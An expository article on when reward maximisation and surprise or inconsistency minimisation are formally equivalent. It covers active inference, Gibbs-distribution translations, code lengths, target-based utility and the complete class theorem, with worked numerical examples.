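# Formal equivalence between reward maximisation and surprise or inconsistency minimisation

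## Reward, surprise and inconsistency, and what "equivalent" can mean

In economics, neuroscience and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that selects actions based on their likely results. Theorists usually describe an agent mathematically by assuming that it maximises or minimises some quantity. In most of the literature, the agent maximises expected total reward, where reward is a number assigned to an outcome, a state or a whole history. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this idea its classic form in 1944 with expected utility theory. The idea also underlies optimal control and reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which machines learn through trial and error which actions lead to high reward.

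In another tradition, the agent has a probability distribution over what it should encounter and acts so that events are unsurprising. The best-known example is active inference, a theory of perception and action in which an agent acts to make its observations fit its generative model (its probabilistic account of how those observations arise). Satisfaction-based objectives, such as reward, score outcomes by how good they are, while coherence-based objectives, such as surprise, score how well observations, beliefs or behaviour fit one another or a model.

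One strong claim in the field is that reward maximisation is a special case of surprise minimisation. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025), which compares active inference with the economist's theory of choice, quotes the claim that active inference contains the principles of expected utility theory and that, in theory, any reinforcement-learning algorithm could be rewritten as an active inference algorithm. This would matter to economists because their standard account of welfare adds up individuals who each maximise expected utility. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, are more cautious. They call the distinction false "in one sense", because one can read a reward function as the logarithm of a preference distribution, or the reverse, but they add that staying consistent with a distribution is still different from maximising reward. Both remarks are right, but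 explaining why requires some definitions.

### The quantities

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, set reward out in the usual form, a Markov decision process. This consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for every state and action, the probability of each next state. Each state $s$ carries a finite reward $R(s)$. At time $t$ the agent looks for the rule for choosing actions (its policy) that makes the expected sum of later rewards as large as possible:

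$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(s_{t+1}) + \dots + R(s_T)\right].$$

Rewards on states can also cover cases where the reward for reaching a state depends on the previous state and action, if both are counted as part of the current state. For a single decision, the sum of rewards has only one term. Let $Q(o \mid a)$ be the predicted distribution over outcomes that would follow from action $a$, and let $r(o)$ be the reward of outcome $o$. The agent then takes the action with the largest expected reward, $\sum_o Q(o \mid a)\, r(o)$.

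Surprise, or surprisal, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a stated distribution gives to an outcome:

$$S(o) = -\log P(o).$$

With natural logarithms, a certain outcome has a surprise of 0, a fair coin landing heads has 0.69, and a one-in-a-hundred event has 4.61. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) points out in a footnote that surprise in this sense need not involve any feeling of surprise. The same event can be likely under one distribution and unlikely under another, so "minimises surprise" has no definite meaning unless the distribution is stated.

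The everyday word "surprise" has a broader meaning than the formula. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 mathematical definitions. In its opening example, a person opens the curtains and sees fresh snow after a forecast of warmth and sun. Shannon surprise, the logarithmic measure, captures how improbable the snow was, while some of the other measures capture how far the person's beliefs must shift. Another measure, Bayes Factor surprise, divides the probability of the observation under the agent's original belief by its probability under the current belief. If the original probability rises while the current one stays fixed, Bayes Factor surprise increases, but Shannon surprise stays the same or falls, depending on whether the agent allows for a sudden change in its environment. The choice of definition therefore matters, and the results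 that connect surprise to reward concern Shannon surprise.

Actions rarely fix a single outcome, so what an agent controls is an average. Let $C$ be a preference distribution, a fixed probability distribution over outcomes that gives preferred outcomes high probability. (One standard way to get $C$ from rewards is to exponentiate them and rescale the results to sum to one.) The expected surprise of an action is the average, over its predicted distribution, of surprise measured against $C$. Information theorists call this the cross-entropy:

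$$H(Q, C) = -\sum_o Q(o) \log C(o).$$

Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution measured against itself:

$$H(Q) = -\sum_o Q(o) \log Q(o).$$

It measures spread. A sure outcome has entropy zero, and $n$ equally likely outcomes have entropy $\log n$. Subtract the entropy from the expected surprise and what remains is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $Q$ from $C$:

$$D(Q \,\|\, C) = \sum_o Q(o) \log \frac{Q(o)}{C(o)} = H(Q, C) - H(Q).$$

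The second equality expands the logarithm of a quotient. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $Q$ and $C$ are the same distribution. It is infinite whenever an outcome has positive probability under $Q$ but probability zero under $C$.

Coherence need not involve a preference distribution. The inconsistency of a set of probabilistic claims is the smallest total weighted divergence that any single joint distribution can have from them. Less formally, it is how badly even the best compromise fits claims that cannot all be true together.

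### Three things called surprise minimisation

An agent that minimises its expected surprise under a fixed $C$, and can bring about any outcome, does best to guarantee the outcome that is most probable under $C$. If it instead minimises the divergence from $C$, the best result is to reproduce $C$ itself, including the improbable outcomes. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues define the objective of active inference as minimising this divergence, for agents that can see which state they are in.

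An example from *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) shows the difference. Three outcomes have preferred probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. One action always produces the first outcome, and the other is a fair gamble between the second and third. Expected surprise is $\log 3$, about 1.10, for the certain action and the average of $\log 6$ and $\log 2$, about 1.24, for the gamble, so an agent that minimises expected surprise chooses the certain action. Divergence is expected surprise minus entropy. The certain action has zero entropy and the gamble has entropy $\log 2$, about 0.69, so their divergences are 1.10 and 0.55, and an agent that minimises divergence gambles. Gottwald and Braun ask whether the agent should match the desired distribution or whether it is good enough to choose actions that lead to outcomes with a high desired probability.

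There are also surprise minimisers with no $C$ at all. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built one for video games and simulated robots. It keeps a learned model, a distribution that the agent fits to its own past observations and that changes as it acts. When the agent reaches a new state $s_t$ it receives

$$r_t = \log p_{t-1}(s_t),$$

which is the surprise of that state with the sign reversed, under the model as it stood a moment before. Then it refits the model with $s_t$ included. Nobody tells the agent which states are good. Familiar states score well because they are familiar, and in a game like Tetris, where new pieces keep disturbing the board, that turns out to be enough for the agent to learn to play. Since the formula is literally a reward, this agent is a reward maximiser too, in a thin sense, though its reward for a given state depends on what it has already lived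 through. The sign is also up to the designer: *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives one version that punishes the agent for improbable states and another that rewards it for them.

These objectives are easiest to tell apart by how they treat entropy. Expected surprise under a fixed $C$ has no entropy term. Divergence subtracts entropy from expected surprise, so if two actions have equal expected surprise, minimising divergence favours the one with more spread-out outcomes. With a learned model, entropy enters with the opposite sign. Berseth and colleagues show that once the model is accurate, the agent's expected surprise equals the entropy of the states it visits, so the agent reduces it by visiting a narrower range of states.

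### A running example

Suppose that there are three outcomes, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and three actions with the following probabilities of bringing them about.

| Action | $x$ (reward 1) | $y$ (reward 0.8) | $z$ (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $b$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A reward maximiser chooses $a$, because the expected rewards are 1 for $a$, 0.9 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. Three surprise minimisers in the same position, one for each sense of the phrase, will take three different actions.

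That announcement depends on two things the table doesn't specify. One is the inverse temperature $\beta$, a positive number that sets how sharply reward differences become probability differences in $C$. The rewards of $x$ and $y$ are close, so their probabilities are also close unless $\beta$ is large. Even $z$, with a reward of zero, has a probability above zero. The other is the agent's history, since an agent that has mostly encountered $z$ will learn a different model from one that has mostly encountered $x$. The disagreement appears when $\beta$ is moderate and the agent has mostly encountered $z$.

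### Four strengths of equivalence

The claim that reward maximisation and surprise minimisation are equivalent can mean as little as that both lead to the same choice in one problem, which is easy to arrange. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues show that an active inference agent maximises reward if its preference distribution puts all its probability on the reward-maximising trajectories. But one must already know those trajectories to write down the distribution. In the running example, this distribution is a $C$ with all its probability on $x$. Action $a$ then has zero divergence, so the divergence minimiser takes it, as the reward maximiser does.

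The two agents agree only on choosing $a$. Actions $b$ and $c$ can each produce an outcome that this $C$ rules out, so both have infinite divergence, and the divergence-minimising agent has no reason to prefer $b$, with an expected reward of 0.9, to $c$, with an expected reward of zero. If $a$ were unavailable, the two agents might choose differently. A stronger equivalence therefore requires them to rank all the options in the same order. Even this means little if one may choose the probabilities after seeing the ranking, because one can always assign scores to finitely many options in the right order, and those scores may not be useful in the next problem. Sajid and colleagues notice a similar circularity in ordinary talk of reward, where a person goes to the café because coffee is rewarding, and coffee is rewarding because the person goes to the café to get it.

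A far more demanding standard requires the two objectives to rank the options the same way in every problem under one fixed translation. The translation is a rule that turns any reward function into a distribution without referring to the available actions or their probabilities. Modirshanechi and colleagues apply a test of this kind to measures of surprise. They call two measures indistinguishable if one is a strictly increasing function of the other for every belief, every observation and every cue that precedes it. An experimenter can then use either measure to make equally good predictions.

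Some pairs pass this test only under an extra assumption. If the agent's original belief gave every observation the same probability $k$, Bayes Factor surprise is $k$ divided by the observation's current probability. This equals $k e^{S}$, where $S$ is the Shannon surprise under the current belief, so the two measures rise and fall together. If the original probabilities differed between observations, the two may not move together. Such an equivalence is guaranteed only for problems that meet its condition, so anyone who relies on it has to check that their problem does.

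For choices under uncertainty, a translation must do more than keep the *outcomes* in order, because the agent compares averages. Suppose the agent can have $y$ for sure or an even gamble between $x$ and $z$, with expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.5. Raising every reward to the fourth power keeps the outcomes in order, but the expected reward of $y$ falls to about 0.41 while the gamble's stays at 0.5, so the preference reverses. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant preserves the preference, because the averages change in the same way. To preserve every ranking, a translation between reward and expected surprise must be of this kind.

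Two agents could agree on every ranking and still differ internally, so the strictest standard requires the same learning and computation, meaning the same intermediate quantities and the same response to new data. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues distinguish active inference as a principle from active inference as a process theory, which is a hypothesis about the computations by which a brain might carry out the principle. Gottwald and Braun similarly distinguish "as if" models, which only describe the resulting behaviour, from mechanistic models, which are meant to represent the agent's actual reasoning. They observe that a process can be designed with no explicit notion of entropy or its costs and still make choices that look, to an outside observer, like an optimal trade-off between utility and entropy.

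A fixed translation that works in every problem would show that the contrast between reward and surprise is only notation, at least as regards the agent's goal. A theorist could then use whichever vocabulary made the algebra shorter. Agreement within a single problem, on the choice or even on the whole ranking, would not show this, because it is too easy to construct. Gottwald and Braun regard one such restatement as notational, arguing that recasting a trade-off between utility and entropy in terms of surprise rewords the same probabilistic concepts in log-space. For an engineer who has to build the agent, or a neuroscientist who wants to know what its neurons compute, the contrast is notational only if learning and computation coincide as well.

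The learned model is hard to fit to either standard. Its distribution depends on what the agent has seen, so no rule can derive it from the rewards of $x$, $y$ and $z$ alone. One can still call the result a reward, as Berseth and colleagues do, but only if the reward depends on the agent's history as well as on the outcome.

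## Turning a reward into a probability, and back

To turn a reward function $r$ into a preference distribution, choose an inverse temperature $\beta > 0$, exponentiate the rewards and rescale:

$$C(o) = \frac{e^{\beta r(o)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{o'} e^{\beta r(o')}.$$

Exponentiating a reward gives a positive number, whatever the reward's sign. Physicists call the formula the Gibbs distribution and use it for the probability that a system is in each of its states, with low energy in place of high reward.

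An agent that minimises expected surprise under this $C$ ranks every lottery (every way of assigning probabilities to the outcomes) exactly as a reward maximiser does. The proof starts from the surprise of a single outcome, $-\log C(o) = \log Z - \beta r(o)$, and averages it over the predicted distribution of an action $a$:

$$\begin{aligned}
H(Q_a, C) &= -\sum_o Q(o \mid a) \log C(o) \\
&= \sum_o Q(o \mid a)\,\bigl[\log Z - \beta r(o)\bigr] \\
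&= \log Z \sum_o Q(o \mid a) - \beta \sum_o Q(o \mid a)\, r(o) \\
&= \log Z - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_a[r].
\end{aligned}$$

The last step uses the fact that the probabilities of any action's outcomes sum to one. For two actions $a$ and $b$, $\log Z$ cancels:

$$H(Q_a, C) - H(Q_b, C) = -\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_a[r] - \mathbb{E}_b[r]\bigr).$$

Since $\beta$ is positive, $a$ has the lower expected surprise exactly when it has the higher expected reward. The proof puts no restriction on $Q$, so the two rankings agree even on lotteries that no current action can produce. The construction of $C$ also doesn't depend on which actions are available. This is the demanding kind of equivalence, in which one fixed translation works for every problem.

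In the running example at $\beta = 1$, $Z = e^1 + e^{0.8} + e^0 \approx 5.94$.

| Outcome | Reward | Probability under $C$ | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| $y$ | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| $z$ | 0 | 0.17 | 1.78 |

Action $a$ always produces $x$, so its expected surprise is 0.78. Action $b$ averages the surprises of $x$ and $y$, which gives 0.88, and action $c$ always produces $z$, at 1.78. Action $a$ therefore has the lowest expected surprise, just as it has the highest expected reward, and the gap between $a$ and $b$ is 0.10 on both scales. At $\beta = 5$ the gaps in expected surprise are five times as large and the order is the same. The translation also ranks $y$ for certain above an even gamble on $x$ and $z$, as expected reward does, whereas the fourth power of reward did not. The expected surprises are 0.98 and 1.28, and the difference of 0.3 matches the difference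 in expected reward.

Only an exponential formula works. A reward maximiser is indifferent between $y$ for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of $x$ and a 20% chance of $z$, because both are worth 0.8. A surprise minimiser is also indifferent only if the surprise of $y$ is the same weighted average of the surprises of $x$ and $z$, and 80% of 0.78 plus 20% of 1.78 is 0.98, as required. The same argument applies to any three outcomes with different rewards, so surprise must be a straight-line function of reward. Since surprise is the negative logarithm of probability, probability must be an exponential function of reward.

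### Back to reward

In the other direction, start with any $C$ that gives every outcome a positive probability, and define

$$R(o) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log C(o) + k$$

for any positive $\beta$ and any constant $k$. The expected reward of an action is then $k - H(Q_a, C)/\beta$, which rises as expected surprise falls. Gottwald and Braun's three outcomes, with preferred probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, make a quick check. With $\beta = 1$ and $k = \log 6$ their rewards are 0.69, 0 and 1.10. The action that always yields the first outcome is worth 0.69 and the fair gamble on the other two is worth 0.55, so the reward maximiser takes the certain action, as the minimiser of expected surprise did.

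Converting $r$ to $C$ and back returns the original rewards if $k = (\log Z)/\beta$, and otherwise returns them shifted by a constant. $C$ alone doesn't determine $\beta$ and $k$, but the choice doesn't affect expected surprise. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies every exponential and $Z$ by the same factor, which cancels, so $C$ stays the same. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ also leaves $C$ unchanged.

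Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues describe $\beta$ as a measure of how motivated the agent is to occupy rewarding states. However, $\beta$ does not affect the choices of an agent that minimises expected surprise alone. It affects choices only when the objective also contains an entropy term, as in active inference.

### Conditions

The total $Z$ must be finite. It always is when there are finitely many outcomes with finite rewards, as in the setting of Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, but it may not be when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose outcome number $n$ has reward $-\log n$. Then $Z$ is the sum of $1/n^\beta$ over all $n$, which is finite only if $\beta$ is greater than 1. If infinitely many outcomes all have the same reward, no $\beta$ works, because no probability distribution can give infinitely many separate outcomes the same positive probability. A reward maximiser doesn't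 have this problem, since it can compare expected rewards without computing $Z$.

A finite reward always becomes a positive probability. To give an outcome probability zero, the designer must give it a reward of minus infinity. A gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of that outcome then has an expected reward of minus infinity, the same as if the outcome were certain, so the agent can no longer prefer the smaller risk. The continuity axiom of standard expected utility theory excludes such cases. A designer who wants the agent to prefer a small risk of disaster to a large one should use a very low but finite reward, or equivalently a very small but positive probability.

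$C$ must also be the same for every action. Rescaling the exponentials separately for each action, over only the outcomes that action can produce, can change how the actions rank. In the running example, $x$ is the only possible outcome of $a$, and $z$ is the only possible outcome of $c$, so each would get probability 1 and surprise 0. The worst action, $c$, would then tie with the best, $a$, and $b$ would come last with an expected surprise of 0.70. The proof fails because $\log Z$ now differs between actions and no longer cancels. When the reward does depend on the action, for instance because one action takes more effort, we can count the action as part of the outcome and build a single $C$ over the action-outcome pairs.

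A similar problem arises with sequences. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues extend $C$ from states to whole trajectories by multiplying its values at each step. Rewards add up over time, so their exponentials multiply and surprises add, with each step contributing its own $\log Z$. This doesn't change how trajectories rank in their setting, where all have the same length. But suppose an agent in the running example can collect $x$ once and stop, or collect it twice. The second plan has twice the reward (2 against 1) but also twice the surprise (1.56 against 0.78), so a reward maximiser continues while a surprise minimiser stops. Rescaling once over all the trajectories together restores the agreement, because every trajectory then has the same constant.

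### Losses as code lengths

Statisticians and coding theorists turn losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed, into probabilities in the same way. They start from prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends. For example, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code with lengths of 1, 2 and 2 bits. Raising 2 to the power of minus each length gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which sum to one. By Kraft's inequality, this sum is at most one for any prefix code, and any lengths that satisfy this condition belong to some prefix code. Grünwald (2007), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, a textbook on learning as data compression, presents the result under the heading "Code Lengths 'Are' Probabilities". A short codeword corresponds to a probable outcome, and the ideal code length of an outcome is its surprise.

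Code lengths are useful even when nobody sends a message. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* states that the theory concerns only the lengths, not actual encodings, and it therefore allows lengths that are not whole numbers. One of its examples gives the integer $k$ a length of $2 \log_2 k + 1$ bits. The corresponding probabilities, $1/(2k^2)$, sum to about 0.82. Probabilities that sum to less than one are called "defective". This is harmless, because rescaling them to sum to one shortens every code length by the same amount.

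Any loss function $\ell$ can now enter. Choose a positive number $\eta$, which does the work of $\beta$, and the distribution $e^{-\eta \ell(o)}/Z$ has code lengths

$$L(o) = \eta\, \ell(o) + \log Z.$$

Grünwald calls this construction "entropification". With squared error as the loss, it produces a bell curve centred on the forecast. Moving the curve doesn't change the area under it, so $Z$ is the same for every forecast, and the forecaster who minimises average squared error also minimises average code length. If outcomes could fall only within a limited range, part of the curve would be cut off. The amount cut off, and so $Z$, would depend on the forecast, and the agreement could fail as it did for $C$.

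The unit of code length is a convention. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for training classifiers, as a code length, measured in nats or bits depending on the base of the logarithm. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 1/4, the loss is 1.39 nats or 2 bits. Changing the base multiplies every loss by the same number, just as changing $\beta$ multiplies every reward.

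This freedom ends once the exponentiated losses are used for learning. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) describes a generalised form of Bayesian updating, in which the weight of each hypothesis is its prior weight multiplied by $e^{-\eta \times \text{total loss}}$. Suppose that two hypotheses have equal prior weights and total losses of 3 and 5. The hypothesis with the smaller loss gets more weight for every $\eta$, but the ratio of the weights is about 7.4 to 1 at $\eta = 1$ and only about 1.2 to 1 at $\eta = 0.1$. The paper cites an example by Grünwald and Van Ommen in which ordinary Bayesian updating, with $\eta = 1$, does dramatically worse than updating with the right $\eta$ because none of the hypotheses is true.

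### Utility as the probability of success

A different exact translation avoids exponentials altogether. It rescales value linearly, so that the worst outcome becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, and treats the result as the probability that an imaginary yes-or-no event, "success", follows the outcome. With $v$ for the original values,

$$u(o) = \frac{v(o) - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}, \qquad P(\text{success} \mid a) = \sum_o Q(o \mid a)\, u(o) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_a[v] - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}.$$

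The right-hand side increases linearly with expected value, so the action with the highest expected value is also the most likely to succeed. In the running example, the rewards already range from 0 to 1, so the three actions succeed with probabilities 1, 0.9 and 0.

*A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (Cooper, 2013), which dates from 1988, turns values into probabilities so that existing programs for belief networks can be used to make decisions. Belief networks are diagrams of variables and their probabilistic dependencies, and the programs compute probabilities in them. In Cooper's example, a hidden condition is present with probability 0.62, given the evidence. One action is worth 4 if the condition is present and −1 if it is absent, and the other is worth −3 if it is present and 7 if it is absent. Adding 3 and dividing by 10 turns these values into success probabilities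 of 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 1. The first action then succeeds with probability 0.51 and the second with probability 0.38. Undoing the rescaling gives expected values of 2.1 and 0.8, the same as a direct calculation.

*Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods* (Shachter and Peot, 2013, dating from 1992) gives every available decision the same prior probability, supposes that success has occurred, and calculates which decision was most likely to have been taken. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a decision given success is proportional to its prior probability times its chance of succeeding, so with equal priors the most likely decision is again the one with the highest expected utility. In the running example, $a$ gets a probability of 0.53 and $b$ gets 0.47. The equal priors are essential, because if $b$ began twice as probable as each of the others, it would be more probable than $a$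 given success, even with the same outcomes and values.

Maximising the probability of success also minimises $-\log P(\text{success} \mid a)$, the surprise of success, because the logarithm is an increasing function. It is a mistake, however, to move the logarithm inside the average and maximise the *expected log-probability* of success,

$$\sum_o Q(o \mid a) \log u(o).$$

A gamble that gives $x$ with probability 0.9 and $z$ with probability 0.1 has a 0.9 chance of success, so it is better than getting $y$ for certain, which has a 0.8 chance. But the gamble's expected log-probability is minus infinity, because $z$ never succeeds, while that of $y$ is −0.22. Even if $z$ succeeded with probability 0.05, the gamble's expected log-probability would be −0.30, still below that of $y$. An agent that averages logarithms in this way maximises expected reward for a different reward function, $\log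 u$, which penalises bad outcomes more heavily.

So each translation has its own order of operations. With exponentiated rewards one takes logarithms and then averages, and with linearly rescaled rewards one averages the probabilities themselves. Mixing the recipes the other way, by averaging exponentiated rewards, produces an agent that is too fond of gambles: at $\beta = 5$ it prefers the even gamble on $x$ and $z$ to $y$ for certain. (The "optimality variable" of control as inference, a later approach to planning, has exponentiated reward as its probability of success.)

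The linear translation needs a best and a worst value, or at least bounds, while the exponential one needs a finite $Z$. Neither condition implies the other. Rewards of $1/n$ for infinitely many outcomes are bounded but have an infinite $Z$, whereas rewards of $-\log n$ have a finite $Z$ at $\beta = 2$ but no lower bound. The exponential form also handles rewards that arrive in parts better, because it turns sums into products of probabilities and a linear rescaling does not. *Probabilistic Inference in Influence Diagrams (2013)* calls the linear rescaling "Cooper's transformation" and restricts the method to problems with a single value node, so separate contributions to utility have to be added together first.

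### Success as meeting a target

"Success" in Cooper's method is only a computational device, but Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) gave it a meaning in *Expected Utility Without Utility*. They read the expected utility of a gamble as the probability that it does at least as well as an independent random benchmark. They rescale a bounded, increasing utility function to run from 0 to 1 and treat $u(o)$ as the probability that the benchmark is no better than $o$. In the running example, the benchmark is $y$ with probability 0.8 and $x$ with probability 0.2. Outcome $x$ always meets it, $y$ meets it 80% of the time and $z$ never does, so these probabilities match the utilities.

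This benchmark distribution differs from the preference distribution $C$. The most probable benchmark is $y$, whereas the most probable outcome under $C$ is $x$, the better of the two. Utility here is a cumulative probability, so the probability of each benchmark level corresponds to the *extra* utility gained on reaching it. Risk aversion can therefore be read as a belief that the benchmark is likely to be low, which Castagnoli and Li Calzi jokingly compare to believing in Murphy's Law. A risk-averse person's utility rises steeply at first and then flattens, so low benchmarks are more probable than high ones.

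Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extend the result to Leonard Savage's theory of choice, in which the probabilities are the agent's own. They prove that if an agent obeys Savage's axioms, nobody can tell from its choices whether it maximises expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. They consider the choice between the two descriptions a matter of convenience.

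The equivalence holds only if the target is independent of the outcome. Bordley and LiCalzi describe two investments with the same nominal return, one paying it when inflation is high and the other when inflation is low. An investor whose target rises with inflation will value the two differently, which no utility function of the nominal return alone can represent. A target that depends on the outcome can sometimes be replaced by one that doesn't. If a person's target moves part of the way towards whatever they obtain, the outcome meets the new target exactly when it met the old one, so the original target can be used instead. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) treats expected utility as the special case of benchmarking in which the act and the benchmark are independent.

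### Is the preference distribution a belief?

One can object that $C$ isn't really a belief, because an agent can prefer an outcome without expecting it, just as a patient may want to recover without expecting to. Suppose $c$ is the only action available in the running example. The agent knows that $z$ will happen, so its predicted distribution gives $z$ probability 1, but $C$ at $\beta = 1$ still gives it 0.17. If both were beliefs about what will happen next, they would contradict each other.

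The freedom to choose $\beta$ strengthens the objection. The probability of $x$ under $C$ is 0.46 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.73 at $\beta = 5$, yet the two distributions rank every lottery identically. With real expectations, such a difference would affect choices, because someone who thinks $x$ has a 73% chance will accept bets that someone who thinks it has a 46% chance will refuse. The linear translation does better, because its numbers can at least be measured. The utility of $y$ is 0.8 because the agent is indifferent between $y$ and a lottery with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. Even so, Bordley and LiCalzi report that decision theorists who call utility a "preference probability" distinguish it from real probabilities, because it corresponds to no potentially observable event. Bordley and LiCalzi themselves answer that the event is meeting the target. Castagnoli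 and Li Calzi offer three readings of the benchmark (the value of walking away from the choice, an imperfectly known threshold, a standard of what is fair to expect) and admit that none completely convinces them.

Active inference theorists reply partly by definition. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues use "beliefs" to mean probability distributions, not beliefs in the everyday sense. They describe preferences as an optimism bias in the agent's model, which treats preferred sensations as more likely. They also describe a preference as something the agent believes it is likely to work towards. *What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) goes further and replaces reward with prior beliefs about the states the agent should occupy. The same trade between values and beliefs arises with the complete class theorem. In the paper, the agent expects its own movements from state to state to minimise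 cost, and acts to make that expectation true. The expectation can be a belief in the everyday sense, but only where the agent has enough control, so this doesn't help with the agent whose only option is $c$.

Friston and colleagues also hope to escape a circularity like the one in the café example. Translating rewards into priors doesn't remove it, because a prior made by exponentiating a reward contains the same information as the reward, up to scale and a constant. They therefore look for a separate origin for the priors, in learning at slower timescales and ultimately in natural selection. A reward theorist could explain the origin of rewards in the same way.

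The objection is right about the psychology, but it doesn't affect the proof. The proof needs $C$ to be positive and to sum to one, but it doesn't need the agent to expect anything. The agent lowers a score calculated from $C$, which needn't make the world any more predictable to it. $C$ also has to respond to evidence differently from an ordinary belief. An agent confined to $c$ will see $z$ repeatedly, and an ordinary belief would raise the probability of $z$ towards 1. In $C$ that probability has to stay at 0.17, because otherwise $z$ would soon become the preferred outcome.

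## The complete class theorem and the trade between beliefs and values

Active inference theorists have another argument for treating values as beliefs, based on the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1947. Roughly, the theorem says that any way of acting on data that isn't plainly wasteful is also what some Bayesian would do, where a Bayesian is someone who starts with a probability for each possibility and updates it on the evidence. Wald's definition of "wasteful" doesn't mention beliefs, so the theorem derives them rather than assuming them. According to *Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive*, a blog post on the theorem, this result increased interest in Bayesian methods among statisticians in the 1950s. Friston, Adams and Montague cite the theorem when they replace cost functions with prior beliefs, and whether it supports them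 depends on its assumptions.

### The theorem in a finite problem

An agent doesn't know which of finitely many states of nature $\theta$ is the true one. It sees data $x$, which have probability $P(x \mid \theta)$, and follows a decision rule $d$, which gives the probability of each action for each possible $x$. Acting on $a$ when the state is $\theta$ costs the agent a loss $L(\theta, a)$. The risk of a rule in a state is its average loss there:

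$$R(\theta, d) = \sum_x P(x \mid \theta) \sum_a d(a \mid x)\, L(\theta, a).$$

Each rule has a risk in each state. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one, and a rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. To compare rules that don't dominate each other, a Bayesian averages each rule's risks, weighting each state by its prior probability $\pi(\theta)$. A rule is Bayes-optimal for $\pi$ if no rule has a lower average risk $\sum_\theta \pi(\theta) R(\theta, d)$.

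The theorem for finite problems is then as follows. *Given a loss function, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior.*

As an illustration, take a walker who has to decide what to bring without knowing the weather.

| Choice | Loss if wet | Loss if dry |
|---|---|---|
| Raincoat | 0 | 4 |
| T-shirt only | 4 | 0 |
| Umbrella | 1 | 1 |
| Fleece | 3 | 3 |

The umbrella dominates the fleece. If $p$ is the prior probability of rain, the raincoat has an expected loss of $4(1-p)$, the T-shirt $4p$ and the umbrella 1. So the raincoat is best when $p$ is above 3/4, the T-shirt when it is below 1/4, and the umbrella in between. Each of the three admissible choices is best for some range of priors, but no prior makes the fleece best.

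Data can change which choices are admissible. Suppose the walker can consult a forecast that is right 80% of the time in either kind of weather. If the walker wears the raincoat when the forecast is for rain and the T-shirt otherwise, the risk is $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$ in both states, so this rule dominates always carrying the umbrella.

The theorem also requires randomised rules. Suppose there is no forecast and the walker has lost the umbrella. Neither the raincoat nor the T-shirt dominates the fleece, since each is worse than the fleece in one kind of weather. But no prior makes the fleece best, because the expected losses of the raincoat and the T-shirt, $4(1-p)$ and $4p$, would both have to be at least 3, and they add up to only 4. The theorem still holds because the walker can toss a coin between the raincoat and the T-shirt. The coin toss has an expected loss of 2 in either kind of weather,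 so it dominates the fleece.

### The prior as a direction in space

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*, give a geometric proof, which is short when there are finitely many states. With $n$ states, a rule has $n$ risks, one for each state, which define a point in $n$-dimensional space. The set of all such points is the risk set, $S$. It is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points, because an agent can use one rule with probability $\alpha$ and another the rest of the time.

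Take an admissible rule with risks $r = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$, and let $B$ be the set of points that are lower than $r$ in every coordinate. No rule has its risks in $B$, because such a rule would dominate the admissible one. So $S$ and $B$ are convex sets that don't overlap, and the separating hyperplane theorem guarantees a flat surface between them (a line, when there are two states). In algebra, there are weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, not all zero, such that

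$$\sum_i w_i b_i \le \sum_i w_i s_i \quad \text{for every } b \in B \text{ and } s \in S.$$

None of these weights can be negative. If $w_1$ were, we could lower $b_1$ as far as we liked without leaving $B$, and the left side would grow past any limit. Also, $B$ contains points as close to $r$ as we like, so the inequality still holds with $r$ in place of $b$:

$$\sum_i w_i r_i \le \sum_i w_i s_i \quad \text{for every } s \in S.$$

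We now divide the weights by their total to get non-negative numbers that sum to one, which form a prior. By the inequality, no rule has a lower average risk under this prior than the rule we started with, and this completes the proof.

The prior is therefore the direction perpendicular to the separating surface. In the walker's problem without a forecast, the umbrella is the corner of the risk set at (1, 1). Many lines touch a corner without cutting into the set, so a range of priors makes the umbrella best. A walker who tosses a coin between the raincoat and the umbrella is on an edge, where only one line does so. The direction perpendicular to that line gives rain a probability of 3/4.

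The proof needs further assumptions when there are infinitely many states. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi assume that the set of states is compact (roughly, bounded and including its edges), that each rule's risk varies continuously with the state, and that the risk set includes its lower boundary. When these conditions fail, an admissible rule may be only a limit of Bayes-optimal rules, or may minimise an average with weights whose total is infinite, so they can't be probabilities.

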